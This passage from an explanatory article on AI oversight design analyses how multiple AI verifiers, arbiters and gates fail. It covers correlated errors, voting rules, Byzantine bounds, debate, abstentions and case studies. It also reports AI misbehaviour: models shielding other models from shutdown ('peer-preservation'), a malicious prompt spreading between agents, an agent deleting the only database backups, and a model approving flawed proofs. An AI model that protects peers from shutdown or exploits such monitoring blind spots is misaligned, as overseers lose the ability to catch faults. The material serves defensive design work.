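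If the verifiers' errors were independent, both would miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the faults, so four faulty changes would pass. If their errors instead had a correlation of 0.3, on faulty and sound changes alike, the false-agreement formula would add 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 4.8 percentage points, and about nine would pass. The second verifier would then catch about 11 of the 20 faults that the first one missed, compared with 16 for an independent verifier.

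The pair rejects a sound change if either verifier objects. Adding their rates gives 10%, but this counts twice the changes that both reject, which make up 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 1.7%. The pair therefore rejects 8.3% of the sound changes, about 75 of them. The correlation helps here, since independent verifiers would have rejected 88.

Before any review, 10% of the changes were faulty. Among approved changes, the share falls to 2.3% with one verifier and 1.1% with two. The first verifier wrongly rejects about 0.6 sound changes for each fault it stops, while the second wrongly rejects about 2.7 for each additional fault. If letting a fault through does more harm than delaying three sound changes, the second verifier is worth having, before considering its other drawbacks.

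### Majority, unanimity and a single approval

The engineer could combine the verdicts differently. She could let a change pass when most verifiers approve it, or when any one of them does. To compare these rules for three verifiers, we need to know how often all three make the same mistake, and the correlations between pairs don't determine that. The table assumes that some changes are harder to judge than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and that the verifiers err independently once we know how hard a change is. (The difficulty follows a beta distribution, a common choice for varying probabilities.)

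| A change passes if | Faulty changes passed, correlation 0.3 | Same, if independent | Sound changes rejected, correlation 0.3 | Same, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the only verifier approves | 20 | 20 | 45 | 45 |
| both of two approve | 9 | 4 | 75 | 88 |
| all of three approve | 5 | 1 | 97 | 128 |
| at least two of three approve | 16 | 10 | 30 | 7 |
| at least one of two approves | 31 | 36 | 15 | 2 |
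| at least one of three approves | 39 | 49 | 7 | 0 |

Majority voting is the rule people try first, but here it reduces missed faults, the errors that worry the engineer most, only from 20 with one verifier to 16 with three. Its main benefit is fewer false rejects.

The single-approval rule nearly eliminates false rejects and lets through about twice as many faults as one verifier would. Few designers would choose it for refunds, but a system can end up with it by accident if the worker can resubmit a rejected change to a different verifier each time, because one approval is then enough.

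Requiring every verifier to approve a change catches the most faults, but each added verifier rejects more sound changes for every extra fault it catches. The third verifier stops about four more faults and rejects 22 more sound changes, or nearly six for every extra fault.

The estimate for the third verifier also depends heavily on the assumption about difficulty. With the same accuracy and the same correlation between every pair, the number of faults that all three miss could be anything from zero to nine. It is zero if each pair shares a different set of misses, so that the remaining verifier always catches what the other two overlook. It is nine if the third verifier also misses every fault that the first two both miss, in which case it adds only false rejects. An engineer who has measured only pairs can't tell these cases apart, so before adding a third verifier she should run it on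 the faults that the first two both missed.

### The effective number of checkers

Researchers often reduce all this to one figure, the effective number of checkers. Give each checker a score of 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and suppose that every score has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ. The average of *n* scores then has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The average of *m* independent scores has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

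*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it to calculate how many independent respondents a sample of similar people is equivalent to. With a correlation ρ of 0.3, two verifiers count as 1.5 independent ones, three as 1.9 and nine as 2.6. The total never exceeds 1/ρ, about 3.3 here, however many verifiers the shop adds.

This is a good warning against large panels of similar models, but a poor guide to choosing a panel, partly because the formula leaves out accuracy. Suppose the engineer adds a third verifier that flips a coin. Its errors are uncorrelated with those of her other two verifiers, so the average correlation falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and the effective number rises from 1.5 to 2.5, even though coin flips provide no information about refunds.

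The formula also ignores the rule for combining verdicts. The shop's original verifier and its refund comparison have a correlation of −1, which makes the denominator zero and the effective number infinite. They catch every fault if both have to approve a change, but none if one approval is enough, because each fault gets past one of them.

### Nine judges worth two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports the best-known measurement of this kind. Nine models from seven families decided whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

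The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6, and five judges already provided nearly 2.0. Three other datasets gave values between 2.0 and 2.5, including one in which the judges picked the better of two answers. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more correlated.

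All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the sentence pairs. Kohli calculated that independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. On the other three datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, because the other judges outvoted it. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped. Dropping one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, even though it slightly lowered the effective number.

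A team can't simply use the best judge, though, because finding it requires items with known answers, and the best judge on one dataset wasn't the best on the next. The error rates that Kohli lists give an average accuracy of 67.5% for a single judge, which the panel beat by 4.5 points. A panel does protect a team from relying on one poor judge.

Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous pairs. On 22 of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the people had chosen the winning label. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation, because the nine judges were still worth only about 2.7 independent judges on the pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed.

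Kohli estimates that panels of people have an effective number about twice as high. This comparison is biased in favor of people because their own majority answer was treated as the truth, so an error that most of them shared would have counted as correct.

### Twenty-one judges who beat their best member

A panel at Amazon had about the same effective number and did much better. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used it in *SynthAVE* to check labels on 12,726 artificial product descriptions in four languages. The panel decided whether a description supported, contradicted or left open a particular claim, such as that a laptop stand is silver. Its 21 judges were seven models from different families, each run with three different prompts.

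The average correlation between the 21 judges' errors was 0.36, so together they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Yet the majority was right on 95.2% of the products, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

The scoring favoured the panel. An AI system had written the descriptions, each with an intended label. If the panel's majority agreed with that label, Scarinci and colleagues accepted the label as correct without human review. This settled 88.9% of the products. In those cases the panel was right by definition, and any dissenting judge was counted as wrong. A human expert decided the other 11.1%.

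To see how much this mattered, an expert reviewed 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12. Weighted to match the whole set, these results suggest that about 2% of all final labels are wrong but were counted as correct answers for the panel. Correcting them could erase the panel's three-point lead, but only if the best judge had labeled at least about half of those products correctly. The lead is therefore probably real but may be smaller than three points.

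So two panels with nearly the same effective number led to opposite conclusions about whether to use the panel or its best member. The scoring may account for part of the difference. The tasks may account for more, since it is easier to tell whether a text mentions a colour than whether one sentence implies another, and a vote can't correct a misreading that most models share. Neither study tests these explanations.

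Scarinci and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing three judges. Three different models with one prompt each were right on 91.8% of the products on average, and one model with three prompts was right on 89.9%, so changing the model helped more than rewording the prompt. Nine judges, made up of three models with three prompts each, averaged 93.7%. The other 12 judges in the full panel added only 1.5 points.

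### When the vote counter can fail

These calculations assume that nothing goes wrong when the system combines the verdicts. That is nearly true if a short program counts them, but not if an AI arbiter reads three reviews and decides what they conclude overall, or if a gate ignores the verdicts, as in the coffee study.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out what happens when the voter itself is unreliable. In his 1952 lectures, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics*, he asked how a computer or a brain could work reliably with unreliable parts.

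Suppose a component takes three inputs that should all be the same and outputs the majority. Each input is wrong with probability η (eta), independently of the others. The component malfunctions with probability ε (epsilon), in which case it outputs the opposite of the majority.

At least two of the three inputs are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, which is Condorcet's formula applied to errors. Call this Θ (theta). The output is wrong if the component works and the majority is wrong, which has probability (1 − ε)Θ, or if the component malfunctions and the majority is right, which has probability ε(1 − Θ). Adding these gives

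output error = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If the component works more than half the time, the second term can't be negative, so the output error is at least ε. The result is therefore no more reliable than the last component to handle it, however good the inputs are.

Suppose three independent verifiers are each wrong 20% of the time. If their votes are counted correctly, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. An arbiter that misreports the majority 5% of the time raises the error rate to 14.4%. An arbiter that misreports it 20% of the time raises the error rate to 26%, which is worse than using any one of the verifiers alone.

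A designer could add a second round of voting by building three such groups and having another arbiter take the majority of their results. If each arbiter fails 5% of the time, this reduces the error rate from 14.4% to 10.0%. A third round reduces it to 7.5% but requires 27 verifiers and 13 arbiters in total. Further rounds bring the error rate closer to 5.9% but never below it.

To find where repeated voting stops, set the output error equal to η. One solution is always η = ½, where the output is a coin flip. The other two are

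η = ½ (1 ± √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))).

If ε is below 1/6, the smaller of these is a stable level, approximately ε + 3ε², and repeated voting moves any starting error below one half towards it. If ε is 1/6 or more, no such level exists, and each round of voting moves the error towards 50%, even if the original inputs were very accurate. The 1/6 limit applies to votes among three inputs. With five inputs, the same calculation gives a limit of 7/30, or about 23%.

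Von Neumann's general method for building a whole machine this way needed components that fail less than 0.73% of the time, and it roughly tripled the number of components with each step in the machine's longest chain, which he called impractical. He got below the floor of ε only by replacing the single output with a bundle of many lines, a scheme he called *multiplexing*. Each message is carried by a whole bundle and counts as "yes" if nearly all of the lines are on. No single component can then spoil the message, and a large enough bundle makes the chance of error as small as the designer likes.

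A review system can imitate this for a while by using several arbiters instead of one, but eventually something has to turn their verdicts into a single decision to release the change or not. This is a reason to make the last step as simple as possible, such as a few lines of code that count approvals and record a missing verdict as missing.

All these results require independent errors. Von Neumann assumed that malfunctions were independent to keep the problem simple, but wrote that allowing them to depend on one another would be "a good deal more realistic". In the shop's case, three verifiers whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 miss 16.4% of faults by majority vote, under the same assumption about difficulty as before. With an arbiter that misreports the majority 5% of the time, the system misses 19.7%, compared with 20% for one verifier and no arbiter.

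### Two frozen sensors against a working one

A vote can also produce the wrong result when the votes are counted correctly. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany took off from Perpignan, France, as Flight 888T, to have its systems checked before it was returned to its owner, Air New Zealand. The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls, which the flight computers normally prevent.

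Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the aircraft without covering the sensors. Water entered two of them and froze while the aircraft was cruising, according to *Hands across the sea* (2011), by David and Sartorius of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. Both sensors stuck at almost the same value, and the BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* reports that they stayed there until the end of the flight.

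The computers rejected any sensor whose reading differed too much from the other two. This is a sensible way to find one broken sensor among three, but here two had frozen, so the computers rejected the one that worked. The frozen readings were 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, according to the BEA's final report, whose findings the aviation writer Albright reproduces. The aircraft's monitoring gave the crew no warning.

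At about 3,000 feet, the crew slowed the aircraft to show that the protection against stalling worked. Airbus's manual sets this check at 14,000 feet. The protection never came on, the crew lost control, and all seven people on board died. Besides the vote, David and Sartorius list as causes the improvised programme of checks, the crew's lack of training for such a flight, and a change in the flight controls that left the captain unable to hold the nose down.

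The stall warning sounded at about the right angle, which is how the investigators know that the third sensor was working. The other two were stuck near four degrees and couldn't have set it off, so one sensor must have been enough. The protection used the same three readings but required agreement between sensors, and that rule disabled it. The warning was correct, but it came too late and too low for the crew to recover.

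The same kind of failure has threatened other aircraft. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* describes an incident in which the flight computers had already rejected the third air data unit when the crew switched off the second. Airbus then warned operators about sensors that block at the same angle. After reports of aircraft with several blocked sensors, the US Department of Transportation published a rule requiring new flight-control software across the A320 family.

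Flight 888T also had a check that didn't depend on comparing the sensors with one another. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. With two sensors frozen, the estimates diverged, and a cockpit display showed the crew a message to check the weight. According to the findings that Albright reproduces, nobody noticed the message.

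## How should oversight roles be divided?

A correct warning does no good if nobody notices it, as happened on Flight 888T. A designer has to decide who should notice each kind of error and what they will be looking at when they do.

### A coverage table for the shop

The shop's engineer can work this out in a table before she chooses any models. She first lists the kinds of error that would matter, including errors by the verifier, the arbiter and the gate that acts on their verdicts. Past incidents and customer complaints are good sources. Next to each error, she writes down which participants could notice it and from what evidence. Then she looks for rows that list one participant or none, and for rows where several participants rely on the same evidence.

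Here is the table for the shop's original system, in which the worker writes its own tests and the bookkeeper compares refunds with returned goods once a month.

| Error | Who could notice, and from what | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A slip in the code, such as a wrong variable name | Tests, by running the code; verifier, by reading it | Nothing obvious |
| A lost reply leads to a second refund | Verifier and engineer, by reading the code; bookkeeper, from payments and returned goods | Different evidence before release |
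| The tests leave out a case | Verifier, by reading the tests | A second name |
| The engineer's request is wrong, such as refunding postage that shop policy excludes | Bookkeeper, from payments and the policy | Anyone before release |
| The verifier approves a faulty change | Bookkeeper, if the fault moves money | Anyone, for other faults |
| The verifier rejects a sound change | Worker, from its own evidence; engineer, because her change is missing | Nothing obvious |
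| The arbiter wrongly overrules the verifier | Bookkeeper, if the fault moves money | Someone who reads settled disputes |
| The gate releases a change that the verifier rejected | Nobody | A comparison of rejections with releases |

The double-refund row is less well covered than its three names suggest, because the verifier and the engineer both rely on the code and the bookkeeper gets her evidence weeks too late. Running the bookkeeper's comparison before release requires no additional reviewer and helps more than adding a second verifier, who would bring no new evidence.

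Even an agent that checks its own work can benefit from using different evidence. The coding tool Cursor has an agent that changes a web page, then takes and examines a screenshot of the result. Meiklejohn ranks this method as equal to a separate verifier that only rereads the code. The ranking is based on reasoning, not an experiment, but it fits the double-refund row.

The table can list only errors that somebody has thought of, and the engineer might never have thought of lost replies. Checks on outcomes partly solve this problem. For example, comparing refunds with returned goods would reveal a double payment even if its cause isn't in the table.

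### Who may approve, halt and reopen

Accountants have long divided duties so that one person's mistake or theft can't get through every step of a transaction. For example, the employee who orders goods doesn't also approve the invoice and record the payment. Accountants call this *separation of duties*, and three of its rules also apply to AI agents.

No agent should approve its own work. By the time the worker submitted the refund change, it had already accepted every assumption in it. This rule is easy to break without noticing. The shop has a separate verifier, but the worker wrote the tests, so nobody checked its assumptions about how the payment provider behaves. The worker should still check its own work, because doing so takes little effort and catches slips, but its verdict shouldn't count as an approval.

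The power to halt a change should be separate from the power to approve it. The refund comparison checks only money, so if passing it counted as an approval, a change that exposed customers' addresses could gain a vote from a checker that doesn't test for that. A narrow checker should therefore be able to stop a change but not help approve it. The engineer can grant the power to halt fairly freely, but not without limit, because each holder adds false rejects.

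Someone outside the dispute should be able to reopen the arbiter's decisions. When the arbiter overrules the verifier, the worker's change goes through and the verifier moves on to the next one, so neither has a reason to return to the case. The bookkeeper might have a reason if she finds two payments for the same jacket. The engineer could also read a few settled disputes each week, chosen at random. Reopening a case is of little use unless the shop can undo the change, so the shop has to keep the previous version ready.

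### Gates in sequence

These rules don't specify how to arrange the checkers. In the simplest structure, a change passes through one check after another, and any of them can stop it. The checks that use the fewest resources usually come first, so that the verifier doesn't spend time on code that won't run.

*A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes an elaborate version for AI-written code. One gate checks the quality of the specification, the statement of what the program should do. Eighteen more compare the code and its tests with the specification for each use case, and another applies 188 fixed rules. No language model helps decide any gate's verdict. An optional review uses three models from different vendors, with another model as arbiter, but it isn't a gate.

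The worker can't change the result of such gates by arguing, and the same code gets the same result every time. Beyond the rules they already contain, the gates can't check whether the code does what the specification's author intended. In a coverage table, all eighteen gates would go in the same row because they rely on one document.

### Checkers that nobody can persuade

Tests and proofs are only as good as their specification, but having no specification is worse. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) argues that an AI reviewer with no specification can only compare the code with itself. Zietsman planted bugs in short functions and had AI models review them without telling the models what the functions should do. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as an error in handling leap years, in every run.

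Bugs that broke the conventions of a particular trade were much harder to catch. Four AI reviewers each checked five functions with such bugs, five times per function. One function broke the medical coding rule that an external cause of injury can't be the main diagnosis, and all four reviewers missed it every time. Another swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught this bug in every run, while the other three never did. Claude's reviews described the swapped figures as the correct rule every time.

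Executable scenarios, which state what a function should return in a given case, caught all the bugs, but this was almost guaranteed because whoever wrote them knew where the bugs were. The second experiment accidentally produced more informative evidence when comments in the code stated the conventions, and Zietsman had to remove them because the reviewer was using them as a specification. So an AI reviewer may do well on such bugs if it is also given the specification.

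Zietsman also sorts defects by what could catch them, which helps to fill in a coverage table. The examples from the shop are invented.

| Kind of defect | Example from the shop | Zietsman's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A case that someone could have specified but didn't | A refund larger than the original payment | Better specifications |
| Too many combinations to specify one by one | Every mix of discount, currency and partial return | Tests on many generated inputs |
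| Behaviour that depends on the running system | Slow replies when the provider is busy | Monitoring in live use |
| Poor structure | Two parts of the software that issue refunds in different ways | Rule-checking tools, then AI review |
| A wrong specification | Refunding postage that policy excludes | Feedback from users |

Nobody has tested this classification against real defects, and the double refund shows that the boundaries between its rows are unclear. Zietsman puts network failures in the third row, but the double refund fault belongs in the first once someone thinks of simulating a lost reply.

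No automated check can protect against the problem in the last row, not even a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* argues that tests can't separate correct code from merely plausible code, because they cover only the cases somebody tried. A proof covers all cases, but it establishes only the statement that somebody wrote down.

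Mathematics has the best records of how often that statement is wrong. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written for the proof assistant Lean. Contributors have corrected 291 that didn't express what the mathematicians meant, even though human experts review every contribution. In an audit of 100 statements, 14 didn't match the intended meaning. Seven of those were still reasonable problems at least as hard as the intended ones, and four were impossible to prove. The other three made a weaker claim than intended, and were the only ones that could give a solver undeserved credit.

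Erdős Problem 728, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, shows how this happens. The task is to find whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* such that *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *n*! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Both *a* and *b* must exceed a certain fraction of *n*, and their sum must exceed *n* by a certain margin. The source omitted an upper limit on the sum. Setting *b* equal to *n* makes both products *a*! × *n*!, so the first divides the second, and any large enough *a* meets the remaining conditions. Lean would rightly accept this proof, but it doesn't answer the question Erdős had in mind. The corrected statement adds an upper limit.

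A similar doubt arose in November 2025, when an AI system called Aristotle proved a version of Erdős Problem 124. In the online discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wanted someone to confirm that the formal statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects these problems, then explained that the proof was correct but that Erdős had asked two versions of the question, and Aristotle had solved the easier one.

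Software has the same problem. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports a wrong rounding constant in the formal specification of an encryption library by the company Cryspen. One function should multiply a number by 3,329, divide by a power of two and round to the nearest whole number. For an input of 1 and a divisor of 2, the right answer is 1,665, but the specification gives 2,496. A program proved to match the specification would therefore return the wrong answer. Symbolic Software was in a dispute with Cryspen, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

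*Formal Conjectures* also describes a good way to find such errors. Automated provers regularly try to prove and disprove the statements, and when one succeeds, people check whether an error in the statement made that possible. The shop could copy this by asking an agent to write a change to the refund code that pays customers twice and still passes every test. If the agent succeeds, the tests are incomplete.

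Separation of duties also applies to formal proofs, since someone who writes both a statement and its proof can unintentionally make the statement easier to prove. When an AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared in 2026, a formal proof confirmed it using a statement already in the DeepMind collection.

Proof assistants can have faults too. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (skybrian), an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Ramana Kumar published in July 2026 worked only because of a bug in the proof assistant Lean. An independently written checker, nanoda, didn't have that bug, but Lean (2026) reported that Kumar had shown how one proof could exploit both the Lean bug and a different bug in nanoda. In August, Lean's developers fixed another bug that had let through a false proof, which nanoda had also accepted (Lean, 2026).

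Exploiting these bugs takes a specially constructed proof, so they give little reason to doubt ordinary proofs. According to Computer Things, a software newsletter, they are far rarer than any other way verified code goes wrong. Faults outside the proof are a more practical worry. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes fed unusual inputs to a verified compression program and found a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs. The proof had assumed that this software was sound.

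### Panels and rings

In a parallel panel, several verifiers vote on the same change without seeing one another's verdicts. Its blind spot is whatever they all overlook.

He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, try to reduce the overlap in a system that reviews AI agents' changes to cloud infrastructure. In one of their examples, an agent short of disk space decides to delete a backup folder named "active". It takes the name to mean backups in progress, but the folder holds the only copies that could restore the database. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it.

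Their system selects verifiers with different models and jobs, such as security auditor or database administrator, whose past errors overlap little. Each can read data but can't change anything. The weighted approvals for a proposed change must reach a threshold that rises with the damage the change could do, and a confident rejection from certain roles vetoes it. A separate program then checks the votes and makes the change.

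A single verifier approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, compared with 0.3% under this system. These figures come from scenarios constructed for the test and exclude the ambiguous ones, where verifiers would presumably struggle most. The verifiers also depend on evidence gathered by the proposing agent and a snapshot taken by the system. If both omit something important, a varied panel can miss it as easily as a uniform one.

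In a ring, three agents both write changes and check one another's, with A checking B, B checking C and C checking A. Each change still gets only one reader, so a ring is no more accurate than an ordinary worker and verifier, even though it seems to solve the problem of the endless chain by giving every agent a checker. If all three agents overlook lost replies, the double refund passes whichever agent writes it.

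Members of a ring may also check one another too leniently. Dietrich (2026) warns in *When Roles Fail* of "peer-preservation", a tendency of models to protect other models from being shut down. Nobody seems to have measured whether this makes mutual checking more lenient, but a ring has no outside checker to detect it if it did.

### Why a shared blind spot breaks Byzantine agreement

*Byzantine agreement*, an idea from distributed computing, appears to offer panels a guarantee. It lets a group of computers reach the same decision even if some of them fail in arbitrary ways, such as sending conflicting messages to different members. Tolerating *f* faulty participants requires at least 3*f* + 1 participants in total.

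Suppose that *f* of the *n* participants are faulty. The faulty ones may never answer, so the group has to be able to decide after hearing from *n* − *f*. But the *f* silent participants may be sound but slow, so all the faulty ones could be among those that answered. That leaves *n* − 2*f* sound answers, which have to outnumber the *f* faulty ones. So *n* − 2*f* > *f*, which means *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1.

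The shop would need four verifiers to tolerate a faulty one. It could decide after three answers, since at least two of them would be sound. With only three verifiers, it would have to decide after two answers, and if those disagreed, it couldn't tell which to believe.

The guarantee covers only agreement, so the agreed decision can still be wrong. He and Yu point out that a consensus protocol would carry out the order to delete the backups on every machine. For the guarantee to cover errors, the designer has to count a verifier as faulty whenever it misjudges a change, even if the mistake is honest. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) distinguishes faulty agents from adversarial ones, but both kinds count toward *f*.

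On this reading, *f*, the number of faulty verifiers, depends on the change being judged. Four verifiers that all overlook lost replies may judge most changes correctly and still all be faulty on the refund change, where the bound allows only one fault. Ten verifiers could tolerate three faults, but if the six new ones share the blind spot, all ten will be faulty on that change.

He and Yu trace the problem to an assumption that failures are independent. The theorem doesn't need that assumption, because it holds for any *f* failures, whatever their cause, but independence would justify expecting no more than *f*. Suppose that four verifiers each miss 2% of faults. If their errors are independent, two or more will miss the same fault about 0.23% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, under the same assumption about difficulty as in the voting examples, this happens about 1.9%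 of the time, or about eight times as often.

The number of faulty agents can also change while the system is running. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a malicious prompt that spreads between agents, so a panel that starts with one compromised member soon has several.

Some experiments seem to beat the bound without contradicting the theorem, which covers the worst possible behaviour. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports strong results with six of seven agents faulty, using a method that gives more weight to confident agents. An agent that can recognise a bad answer doesn't have to rely on counting votes. But a verifier can't recognise bad answers that fall in its own blind spot, and it may be quite confident about them.

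### Two advocates before a judge

In a debate with fixed sides, an advocate argues for releasing the change, a sceptic argues against it, and a judge decides from their arguments. Designers hope that the judge can follow an argument it couldn't have come up with. If the sceptic says that a reply could be lost after the money has moved, the advocate has to show that the provider ignores duplicate requests, and the judge only has to decide whether the advocate has shown this.

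*Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026) reviews mixed evidence on debate. Khan and colleagues found that expert debaters helped a weaker judge when the debaters had information the judge lacked. Smit and colleagues found that debate didn't reliably beat simpler methods unless it was carefully configured.

Debate misses any problem that neither side raises. If the sceptic never thinks of lost replies, the judge hears a one-sided case and has no way of knowing it. The better speaker can also sway the judge, as happens with arbiters. Finally, debate depends on the sceptic actually looking for faults.

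### Do models keep to the roles they are given?

Dietrich tested this assumption in a system where three models rate political statements, one critically, one neutrally and one charitably. A fourth model then classified the stance of 150 explanations from each. The stance matched the assigned role in 80% of the critical model's explanations, 89% of the neutral model's and only 10% of the charitable model's.

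The charitable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was partly following its instructions, which also said that fact-checks always took precedence. Dietrich rewrote the instructions to ask for a statement's valid core even when the fact-check contradicted the statement. Claude then stayed charitable in 39% of cases on English statements, and Mistral Large in 67%. This gap may be overstated, because Mistral Large also classified the explanations. Claude never stayed charitable toward a statement it had itself rated as distorting the facts.

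That is arguably good behaviour, since few people would want an agent to defend a claim it believes is false. The results for the critical role matter more for verification. In a separate test, Gemini 2.5 Flash was always critical of the statements it rated least factual, and critical of 78% of those it rated one step higher. It was never critical in the other 56 cases, where its rating was neutral or better.

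The models gave these ratings themselves, so the rating and the explanation may both express the same opinion. Still, the finding suggests that telling a model to be critical doesn't make it doubt what it already believes. A verifier with the double-refund blind spot believes the change is sound. If the finding carries over from political statements to code, which nobody has shown, a sceptic built from that verifier would endorse the change. If forced to object, it would mostly invent faults.

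Eze tested opposed roles by having a single model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, play an advocate, a sceptic and an arbiter that weighed claims from research papers. The advocate's and the sceptic's claims had a similarity of 0.852, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.918 when both had the same kind of prompt. With the opposed roles, the system also marked more claims as contested, 22.0% instead of 15.4%.

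These gains are less impressive than they look. The system treats a similarity above 0.85 as a sign that the roles have collapsed into one, so its average run was on the borderline. A single critic, with no debate, marked 20.1% of claims as contested. Whether the additional claims deserved to be contested could not be checked, because there was no answer key. Eze calls a panel of different models an important alternative but did not test one. In Amazon's panel of product-label judges, changing the model did help more than changing the prompt.

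Prompts can still help if they supply something the model would otherwise not consider. "Be sceptical" adds no information, but "What happens if the reply is lost after the provider has paid?" directs the model to the fault. Giving the sceptic the payment provider's records would help in a similar way. An advocate and a sceptic that share a model and read the same code should have a single entry in the coverage table until a trial on known faults shows that one finds faults that the other misses.

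## What should happen when checkers disagree or fail to answer?

Checkers that detect different faults will sometimes return different verdicts, and occasionally one will return nothing. A designer has to decide beforehand what the system does in each case. One system that searched for mathematical proofs treated a missing answer as an ordinary "no", so its operators couldn't tell the two apart.

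### A gate that could not open

In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) set AI agents to work on an open problem in coding theory. The problem is to find the largest share of erasures that a code can survive when two people exchange bits and an adversary erases some of them. Mathematicians know that the answer lies between 3/5 and 2/3. Most of the relevant mathematics isn't written in a form that a proof assistant can read, so AI models had to check the attempts.

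A coordinator first decided whether an attempt was presented as complete. If so, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed it, and the system accepted it only if all three approved. When a review ended in a technical error or an unreadable reply, the system recorded that the model had not approved. Engineers call this failing closed, and it is sensible because a crash shouldn't let an unchecked proof through.

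Over three runs, which took about 186 hours and cost $5,694, twelve attempts reached the verifiers, and the system accepted none. But in ten cases the Claude verifier had given no judgement. Eight replies contained nothing the system could read, and two requests failed with an error. The system counted each failure as a rejection, and one rejection was enough to block an attempt, so those ten could not have passed even if the other two verifiers had accepted them. The runs finished normally, and the result looked exactly like a unanimous rejection.

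The failures didn't change any outcomes this time, because GPT-5.4 rejected all twelve attempts on their merits. But a correct proof would not have been accepted in those ten cases either, and the operators could have kept paying for a search that had almost no way to succeed.

Twelve cases on one problem are too few to establish how common this is, and Xu and colleagues haven't found the cause, although they suspect the code that reads the model's replies. But the same problem can occur in any system that requires every verifier's approval. If each of three verifiers independently fails to answer on 5% of changes, requiring all three approvals will block about 14% of changes just because a verifier didn't answer.

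### Recording silence as silence

A checker *abstains* when it gives no judgement, whether because of an error, a timeout or declared uncertainty. The proof system should keep its gate closed when a checker abstains, but record abstentions separately from rejections. The gate in *FinVerify* (2026), a framework for checking financial agents, accepts a claim only if every required check passes, rejects it only if a check proves a violation, and otherwise abstains.

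If the verifier timed out in the shop, the change would still not go live, but the engineer would know to restart the verifier and the worker would know that it had nothing to fix. The proof system sent the reasons for each refusal to the agent writing the proofs, and in ten cases those reasons presumably included an error message.

Many timeouts go away on a second try. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a panel of AI judges in which the system requests a failed or invalid judgement up to three times. Retries should depend only on whether an answer arrived, not on the verdict, or the system will keep asking until it gets an approval. Retries won't help if a verifier fails nearly every time, so the program that counts the votes should check whether the remaining verdicts can still satisfy the decision rule and alert someone if they can't.

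Ignoring missing verdicts and combining the rest can also go wrong. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe their own system for spotting AI-generated images, in which a small model combined five scores from three detectors. The software originally stored a detector's failure as a score of zero, which meant "certainly a real photograph". They changed it to store a missing value, but the combining model had never seen missing values in training and treated them as strong evidence that the image was AI-generated. When they gave the system a single-pixel image, four scores were missing and the fifth put the chance that the image was AI-generated at 2%, but the system reported a 99.85% chance.

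A fixed rule outside the model would have prevented this by withholding a verdict unless at least two different kinds of detector had answered. Counting scores is less safe, because three of the five came from versions of one detector, and those versions failed together. Singh and colleagues found the problem only by constructing 14 odd or damaged inputs, since no detector had failed on any of 2,080 ordinary images. The shop's engineer could run a similar test by switching off each verifier in turn and watching what the gate does.

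### Three solutions that only one model accepted

In three of the twelve cases, Gemini approved an attempt that GPT-5.4 rejected. The claimed answer was exactly 2/3 in all three attempts, and Gemini wrote in one review that the proof "elegantly resolves the open problem". If Gemini had been the only verifier, the system would have announced a solution three times.

Xu and colleagues conclude that using different models as critics provided important protection. They acknowledge that no expert has judged the three disputed attempts to confirm that GPT-5.4 was right, although the problem remains open. They also didn't test whether a second review by Gemini would have caught the same errors. Ten of the twelve attempts came from the run in which Gemini wrote the proofs, so Gemini wrote at least one of the three it approved. The protection may therefore have come partly from not letting a model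 judge its own work.

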